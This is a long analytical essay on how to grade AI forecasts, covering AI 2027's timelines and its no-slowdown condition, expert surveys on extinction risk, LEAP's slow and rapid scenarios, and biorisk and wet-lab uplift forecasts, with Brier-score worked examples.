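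The choice of average therefore moves the date by about a year. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At the 65% pace, the same progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected companies to expand their computing power and research staff more slowly in later years. When they accounted for this with a newer model, the period became mid-2028 to mid-2030. This slower growth does not breach the no-slowdown condition, because they expected it to happen without anyone deciding to hold AI back.

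A commentary in Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average obscures the most important miss, since AI's speedup of AI research was only 17% of the prediction. One reply pointed out that revenue had since risen above the story's figure. The 17% also partly reflects a correction to the starting point, because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the story began. An average of speedups, revenues and data centers has no clear meaning unless the grader can defend the weights.

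The measure compares reality with one path, but the technical forecast spread probabilities over a range of dates, most of them later than the story's, so a pace of 65% may fit the forecast's medians rather well. The measure also cannot separate a technical error from a broken background condition, since a government pause would lower the pace just as much as slow research would. This hardly matters for 2025, because the group did not attribute any of the shortfall to a deliberate slowdown.

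The grade improved as more data came in. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised it to about 75% in a note added in July 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which items are included and which average is used. They counted the prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 as more of a miss. Their biggest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion. In the comments on that update, one participant passed on the objection that public awareness doesn't belong in a measure of speed, because AI doesn't advance faster when people notice it.

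### How the dates moved

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model starts from METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete and a guess at the length that would let AI replace a company's programmers. It adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for the help AI gives to its own development. It then estimates when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how fast AI could improve itself after that. Repeated simulations with different inputs produce a range of dates.

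With Lifland's typical inputs, the new model's date for the superhuman coder was about five years later than the date from one version of the old model. He attributed about two of those years to AI giving less help before coding is fully automated. Revised inputs, slower growth in computing and labor, and the computing power that experiments need each added about one more year. None of the difference came from a changed view of governments or of companies' willingness to race.

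The medians then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites as a reason faster progress in agentic coding than the forecasters had expected. The table's "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, which is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Condition |
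|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Not given | 2030 | No catastrophe, slowdown or supply disruption |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | As fast as is technically feasible |

By August the forecasters had added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months,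 giving a date of May 2028.

The sharpest revision came in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. The forecasters all now expected an AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

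Others thought the group had moved too far. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and cannot show how quickly an AI that could do this would master everything else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the timelines would lengthen if companies or governments paced or paused development.

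The November revision again makes the condition easy to miss. Its full title continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which leaves the condition out. In the text, the forecast for AI researchers assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the sentence that gives the 35 to 65% figure does not repeat the assumption. The same post calls for an industry-wide pause, which would be such a slowdown.

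### Whether the condition held in 2026

Whether the condition holds depends partly on which wording a grader uses. Taken literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" never holds, because companies always spend some money and computing power on other things. FutureSearch worries that companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority. That would break the literal condition, but not obviously the November version, which is broken only by a slowdown that is both substantial and deliberate. The November version is easier to check, although a grader still needs a number for "substantial".

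The forecasts concern what the leading company has developed internally, so a delayed release does not by itself violate any version of the condition. In June 2026, a US directive suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. This government intervention restricted who could use the models but did not directly stop Anthropic from building better ones. It could have slowed development indirectly, for instance by reducing revenue for computing power, but a grader would need evidence that it did.

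The same distinction applies when AI companies choose to withhold models. Anthropic was using its Mythos Preview model internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before its April 7 release. Lifland and Jurkovic had expected this kind of gap. Their forecasting models rely on evidence from public systems, so they subtracted a typical lag of 1.2 months to estimate when the milestone would be reached internally. A longer lag would make the milestone harder for outsiders to see but would not delay it. Withholding a model might even speed up research, since chips that are not serving customers can run experiments.

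Chip controls restrict AI development mainly in China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access" (November 2026). The rule is relevant to AI 2027's predictions about how far China trails. It would not explain a late superhuman coder if the leading developer is American, and it cannot explain any prediction that failed before it took effect.

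Some companies have begun to talk about restraint. OpenAI had aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026), it now describes humans and machines working together. It also wants an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Deliberately holding back automation would count as a self-imposed slowdown, but a changed goal for 2028 is weak evidence that anything slowed in 2026.

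In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who increasingly felt unable to slow the race safely on their own and wanted outsiders to impose restraint. They probably would not have wanted this if a slowdown were already under way. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace also suggests that there was no slowdown, though it covers only one company. So the November version of the condition appears to have held for the leading American companies through early December 2026.

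The assumption of no slowdown may not hold through 2027, and the forecasters hope it won't. In July they published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. They explained in August that they found a forecast without slowdowns more informative than one that tries to weigh every possible slowdown. Leaving that estimate to others is sensible, but a government that wants to know what will happen still needs someone to estimate how likely a slowdown is. One reader asked the group to pair its updates with policy forecasts.

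### How to grade the 2027 milestones

A grader should decide what counts as a slowdown before 2027 begins. The grader could, for example, count any government order or company decision that stops or sharply cuts frontier training or internal AI research at the leading developer for at least three months. The slowdown would also have to begin early enough to affect the milestone, since a pause in November 2027 could not explain the absence of a superhuman coder that March.

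If no such slowdown occurs, a forecast gets the same score whether it is read as conditional or unconditional. If one does occur, the grader should void the conditional forecasts and score the unconditional ones as usual. The grader should void a conditional forecast even if its milestone arrives despite the slowdown, because an unmet condition voids successes as well as misses.

Lifland's all-things-considered figure from April 2025 does not clearly fit either reading. The grader could score it under both readings and publish both results, and do the same for the forecasts the group made before it settled the question in August 2026. The group has since edited its supplementary materials, so a grader should use archived copies from the time of each forecast.

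Scoring a median alone tells the grader little, because a 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Kokotajlo's August median for the automated coder amounts to a 50% chance by November 2027. His full range is more useful, with a 10% chance by January 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland gave 10% by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. If there is still no automated coder in April 2030 and nobody has slowed development, Kokotajlo's 90% will score 0.81, while Lifland, who was only slightly above 50%, will score a little over 0.25. If a slowdown in 2028 annuls both forecasts, Kokotajlo will avoid a much larger penalty than Lifland, because a no-slowdown condition gives the most protection to the forecaster with the earlier dates.

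The story needs different treatment because it describes a sequence of events without giving a probability for each. A grader can compare its pace with real progress, but should report separately any shortfall that a deliberate slowdown caused. After the branch point, the grader should compare events only with the ending that matches the leading company's actual decision. If someone slows development before AI has taken over programming, neither ending applies.

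## Expert surveys that ask about slow and rapid AI progress

The AI 2027 group is small enough that its members could agree, in August 2026, on what their dates assumed. Thousands of researchers answering a survey can't do that. Each respondent makes their own assumptions about whatever the question leaves open, and the published median combines their answers. Most surveys of AI risk have left open how fast AI will improve.

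### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its Expert Survey on Progress in AI lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round received answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those in the two earlier rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

The survey states one condition explicitly. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and it tells respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. A nuclear war would clearly violate that assumption, but a government-ordered pause might not, depending on whether a respondent sees it as disrupting science or as regulating an industry. The extinction questions do not repeat the assumption, so a respondent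 who thinks a war could halt AI research has reason to account for that possibility in those answers.

In 2023 AI Impacts gave different respondents different versions of the extinction question. The broadest version, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

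| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question describes only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so a consistent respondent could not give it a higher probability than the first. Yet its median was twice as high. Part of the doubling probably comes from respondents favoring round numbers, since the means are much closer. The 100-year limit also made little difference to the answers, which suggests that respondents either expect nearly all the risk to fall within a century or had no particular date in mind.

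The timing questions show a larger effect. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job. But Sarma and colleagues report that the median date moved by more than 69 years when AI Impacts asked about the full automation of labor instead of tasks. The gap probably comes from the change in how the milestone was described, not from hidden assumptions about wars or governments. A grader who attributed every inconsistency to an unstated condition would therefore be too generous.

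Adding a condition to a question doesn't show the condition's effect if other things change too. The organizers of a public event at Harvard borrowed the broadest AI Impacts question and added the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis. Their audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. But the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers did.

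### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes how it worked. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. These were the median forecasts on AI:

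| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay out prizes, so it used reciprocal scoring for the later dates. Participants predicted what the other participants would say, and those who came closest scored best. The participants with the best scores gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median extinction risk of 0.088% by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%.

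The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring is weak evidence that the lower figures are right. Hadshar points out that they gained it by predicting other superforecasters, who form a small group and have often discussed forecasts together. Reciprocal scoring also cannot reveal an assumption that everyone shares. If the whole field assumes steady progress without saying so, a participant can score well by predicting forecasts that rest on that assumption.

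The tournament included no conditional questions about extinction from AI, but in a later survey, some participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% under this assumption, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Taken at face value, the superforecasters' two figures imply that they gave AGI by 2070 at most about a 22% chance (0.225 / 1). This is only a rough guide, since medians need not obey the law of total probability, and the later question covered extinction from any cause.

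So expectations about the pace of progress explain part of why the superforecasters' risk estimates were low, but not why they disagreed with the experts. Even when assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters gave half the risk that the experts gave without that assumption.

In 2025 the institute graded the tournament's short-range questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. By mid-2025, AI systems had reached scores that most participants had thought unlikely on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Superforecasters had given these results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% respectively, and experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. In July 2025, AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had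 given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all the short-range questions, which covered much more than AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of the long-run risk.

### Errors about the pace of progress

More recent forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of results with the expectations of superforecasters, researchers, company heads and Todd himself. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts also expected progress to be slower than it was, while company heads were slightly too optimistic. In the newest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, the median forecast of over 1,000 researchers was that AI would not solve a problem of the Millennium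 Prize class until about 2054. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, and that its AI agents had found the solution.

Todd made formal forecasts as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. He was more bullish than most of the panel but still underestimated AI progress. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that could take a doctoral student days, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

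Some forecasts lagged behind events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on April 20, 2026. Respondents forecast the longest software task, on METR's measure, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The medians for experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 4 hours, up from a published baseline of 1.5 hours. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, so much of the panel expected AI to reach by December a level it had already roughly reached. METR did not add Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its benchmark until May 8.

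There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly right. Most forecasters, Todd included, also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd compared central estimates with outcomes without applying a proper scoring rule, and the groups did not all answer the same questions. His exercise is therefore better evidence about the direction of the errors than about who forecasts best.

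Forecasters who underestimated how fast a benchmark score would rise cannot excuse the error by saying they had assumed steady progress. The question asks how fast capabilities will improve, so that assumption just repeats the forecast. The pace of progress is a background condition only for forecasts about something else, such as deaths or unemployment.

The forecasters' own accounts also point to error. The tournament teams argued over whether AI would keep improving as developers scaled it up, so they had considered the pace of progress. Todd explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that he often set his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. An unconditional forecast should weigh both possibilities in this way, but his weights turned out to be wrong. He also misjudged the shape of the curves. When progress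 is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, but he had been expecting something more like 10% to 12%.

Still, a grader should not count ten missed benchmarks as ten separate errors, because they share a cause. Take a hypothetical forecaster who thinks fast progress has a 20% chance. If it comes, each of ten benchmarks has a 90% chance of beating the forecaster's central estimate; otherwise, each has a 40% chance. Any single benchmark then has an even chance of beating the estimate:

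0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

If the benchmarks were independent, all ten would beat the estimate about once in a thousand times. With the shared cause, the probability is:

0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

Missing every forecast would therefore be about seventy times more likely than it appears. That result should make a grader doubt the 20%, but it would leave the forecaster's other beliefs largely untested, including any about how dangerous fast progress would be.

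### LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organizations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same surveys. Respondents give unconditional forecasts for some questions. Other questions specify slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030, and respondents forecast what would happen at that pace.

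*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 from a related study. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student, do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It surpasses every freelance programmer and paralegal, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

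An ability counts only if AI can exercise it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. It counts whether or not anyone uses it, so a law against deploying such systems would not turn a rapid scenario into a slow one, though a law against developing them might. The slow scenario therefore leaves the reason for slow progress unstated. It covers worlds where the technology stalled and worlds where a government or the companies held it back, and a forecaster could reasonably think that those carry different risks.

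The panel answered questions about catastrophe between May 19 and June 10, 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of some five-year period:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

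The institute's headline figure, a roughly fivefold increase in risk, matches the forecasts for 2050 and 2100. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, although from a tiny base. The ratio probably shrinks because the scenarios only describe progress up to 2030. A world where progress was slow until then could still speed up over the next seventy years, so the 2% includes the danger from later rapid progress. None of these ratios measures how much risk a deliberate slowdown would remove, since slow and rapid worlds may differ in other ways too.

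The choice of experts may matter more than the choice of scenario. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability for a catastrophe of the same size by 2100 was 12% with no condition, higher than the LEAP experts' 10% under rapid progress. Some opinions may have changed in four years, but the panels also differ. The tournament's figure came from 30 AI specialists in a project about existential risk, while LEAP's panel is larger and includes many economists and policy researchers. Anyone comparing the two figures without knowing who answered could conclude that AI had become safer.

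### Deciding which scenario occurred

A reader needs a probability for each scenario to combine the slow and rapid forecasts into one unconditional risk. LEAP's first report, in November 2025, seemed to supply them. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Critics pointed out that the report had presented this forecast of votes as a probability and had left out that panelists would be choosing the best match. The institute accepted this and revised the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

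The share of the panel that an expert expects to vote for "rapid" can be very different from the probability they would give it of winning the vote. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" gives it no chance of winning. Another might see a 70% chance of a nearly even three-way split with "rapid" just ahead, and otherwise expect it to get no votes. That expert also expects a share of about 23% on average, but thinks "rapid" will probably win. The two numbers are sure to match only if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous.

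Suppose, though, that the shares were probabilities, which would leave 49% for the moderate scenario. The risk of catastrophe by 2100 would then be:

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × *m* + 0.23 × 10%

Here *m* is the risk under moderate progress. If *m* lies between the slow and rapid figures, the total is between 3.8% and 7.8%. The total that the vote forecasts actually imply could be well outside that range. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for probabilities directly. The economists in their study gave moderate or rapid progress an average probability of 61.4%.

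One advantage of asking about votes is that they can be counted. But the scenarios are bundles of abilities that may not arrive together. If AI in 2030 surpasses every programmer but still cannot work in an unfamiliar kitchen, a grader has to weigh software against robots, and the only instruction to respondents is to choose the best match on balance. The scenarios also don't cover every outcome. One critic complained that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, while Murphy and colleagues had summarized it as a plateau near current levels. The institute replied that a world slower than the slow scenario still matches that scenario best.

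A vote would settle these questions only if the organizers fixed its rules now. They would have to say whether a scenario wins with the most votes or needs a majority, and who may vote if the panel's membership changes. The voters would also be grading their own forecasts. A panelist who had given a low risk under rapid progress before a disaster could vote that progress had been "moderate", hoping that the forecast would then not be graded. One such vote would hardly matter among hundreds, but many panelists might be tempted to do the same.

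Narrower criteria are easier to apply. The 2026 survey also included a question about when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Its wording was exact enough to exclude the US directive of June 2026, because the models had already been released. A grader could break each scenario into items of that kind and require, say, two-thirds of them to be met. The items would miss some of what people mean by rapid progress, but nobody would have to argue about the result in 2030.

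### Scoring the Millennium Prize forecast

Graders can already calculate a score for one of LEAP's long-range forecasts. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's solution of September 2026 fits that description. If LEAP resolves the question as "yes" on that basis, the median expert's Brier score will be (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The quarter of experts who gave less than 30% would score worse than 0.49, while the quarter who gave more than 81% would score better than 0.04.

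These scores would make the panel look more accurate than it was, because an event that experts thought only somewhat likely within fifteen years happened in about one year. Forecasts with shorter deadlines show the error more clearly. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, which would score 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

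Early resolution also distorts comparisons between forecasters. A question that asks whether AI will do something by 2040 can resolve "yes" at any time before then, but "no" only in 2040. Anyone who averages scores on resolved questions before 2040 will count only the questions that resolved "yes", so the forecasters who expected the fastest progress will look better than they should. For questions about extinction, the bias runs the other way. A fair grader would wait for the deadline or use questions with fixed yearly dates.

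### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as an academic activity but object to governments relying on its estimates of extinction risk. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they can examine. They think a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI extinction risk.

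Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have counted thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, even after months of discussion, the high end of the AI experts' estimates was at least a hundred times the low end of the superforecasters'.

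Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record, which might otherwise be a reason to trust their judgment, cannot show whether they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it, and the second does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score.

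That figure assumes that the two forecasters predict different events, so the difference between them is small compared with the luck in the outcomes. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation suggests that about 80,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough. Exaggeration could therefore be detected in a field with many rare events. AI catastrophe is not such a field, so their conclusion still holds for the case they care about.

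Their argument that scoring rules encourage inflated estimates is less convincing. They say that an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of their range because the logarithmic score has no upper limit. But under a proper scoring rule, the best report is the average. Someone who finds 1% and one in a million equally believable should report about 0.5%. This is close to the high end, but it isn't inflated, because it follows from what that person believes.

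Forecasters have conceded much of this. Hadshar wrote that there was little evidence about how accurate long-range forecasts are, or about whether superforecasters or experts would do better on AI. The researchers who run the AI Impacts survey describe their respondents' predictions as one piece of a puzzle, not a reliable guide. Murphy and colleagues defend such surveys by arguing that policymakers consult prominent experts anyway, and that surveying a panel for exact forecasts and recording the reasons gives them something better than anecdotes. Narayanan co-wrote that paper without contradicting himself, because LEAP's early surveys mostly asked about things that can be checked later, such as electricity use and working hours.

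The public argument has continued with little of that care. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at over 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such numbers make a guess sound scientific. A few lines after quoting the post, she described it as a forecast for 2030, which would shorten the period from ten years to about four. If a deadline can be lost that quickly, an assumption about the pace of progress is likely to be lost too unless it is stated with the number.

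Some policy questions can be answered without a trustworthy probability. Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities of extinction by AI that differed about tenfold, yet when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. In LEAP's 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. A government could act on that shared reasoning without believing that the risk is 10% or that it is five times as high as under slow progress. But to decide how much economic growth to give up for slower progress, it would need to know the size of the effect, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to such estimates.

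## Epidemic risk forecasts whose condition was met early

The LEAP panel will not learn until 2030 which of its scenarios occurred. In another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a condition that most participants expected to be met after 2030 was met before the institute published the results in July 2025. For that study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

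Participants gave this probability unconditionally and then under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. In a separate question, they assumed that AI had already given many non-experts a dangerous practical skill, and estimated how far safeguards would reduce the risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians:

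| Assumption | Probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to produce influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to troubleshoot experiments. The generalists' answers were similar to the experts'.

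The unconditional 0.3% should already include some allowance for AI passing the test. Suppose a forecaster thought this 5% likely by early 2026. If *r* is the risk when AI has not passed, the law of total probability gives:

0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × *r* = 0.3%, so *r* ≈ 0.24%

This forecaster's 0.3% mostly applies to a world where AI still performs worse than the virologists. Once AI matches them, the forecast is out of date, even if it was sound when the forecaster gave it.

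The median is higher for the written test than for the practical skill, which is odd because a world where half of all non-experts can produce influenza virus sounds much more dangerous than one where AI does well on an exam. The difference is small, and the medians come from separate questions. But several other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, so respondents may have multiplied their baseline by four or five for almost any alarming assumption. If so, the exact 1.5% deserves less weight than the direction of the change.

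### When the conditional forecast becomes the new baseline

After seeing the forecasts, the researchers worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to compare AI with human teams on the test. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best of five teams of virologists. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties, and o3 outperformed 94% of them on those questions. The first model to beat the median virologist came out in February 2024.

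The forecasts of when AI would pass the test were badly wrong. Part of the error may have come from overestimating human experts, since anyone who expected virologists to average 60% on such a test would have thought AI needed a much higher score to pass than it did.

A forecaster who learns that a condition holds, and learns nothing else that matters, should adopt the conditional forecast as the new unconditional one. By that rule, the median expert's risk estimate for 2028 should have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%.

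Two sources word the condition differently, which complicates this a little. The institute's summary describes an evaluation "performed in the first quarter of 2026", while a Forecasting Research Institute memo on the same study refers to results "achieved in the first quarter of 2026". The April 2025 result satisfies the summary's wording as long as AI would still match the virologists in early 2026, which is hard to doubt. A very literal reader of the memo could void the forecast because AI matched them a year too soon. That would be unreasonable, but the extra year does matter because it gives people longer to misuse the ability before 2028 and gives companies and governments longer to prepare.

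The 0.4% forecast depends on more than the two safeguards in the institute's headline finding: measures against jailbreaking (tricking an AI into answering requests it should refuse), and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The fuller description adds that frontier models must be proprietary. On that wording, the 0.4% hardly applied in December 2026, when anyone could download a model that, by Raschka's estimate, was about three months behind the best closed ones. The 0.4% also assumes that half of non-experts can produce the virus. The published medians include no figure for AI passing the test with safeguards in place, so nobody can simply replace the 1.5% with 0.4% when a company adds a filter.

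TIME covered the study in July 2025 under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", and reported that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. The factor of five is right, but it compares estimates made under two assumptions about AI rather than estimates for two different years. Some of the increase came from AI improving, and some came from researchers discovering how good it already was, which raised the estimate without raising the danger.

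The institute does not appear to have asked the same 68 people for a new unconditional forecast, and it has published no second round. It is therefore unknown whether the experts would have moved to 1.5%, the figure their own answers implied.

### Scoring forecasts of a laboratory trial

Epidemics on this scale are too rare for the outcome in 2028 to settle whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better forecast. Even if the true risk were 1.5% every year, the expected difference in score would take about 1,600 independent years to reach twice its standard error. Graders need an outcome that is known sooner and varies more.

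Between June and August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial to test whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. The main measure was the share of each group that completed three core tasks within eight weeks. In the AI group, 5.2% completed them, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759).

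In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) forecast these results before they were known. The multiplier in the last column is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Multiplier |
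|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

A grader should allow for luck, because only about four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, and about five of the 76 in the internet group. If each person in the internet group had a 12% chance of success, five or fewer would succeed in about 9% of trials, so the forecast for that group may have been nearly right. Luck does not plausibly explain the gap between the forecast and the result for the AI group. If each person in that group had a 27% chance, four or fewer would succeed in about one trial in a million. Even with the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen less than once in 200 trials.

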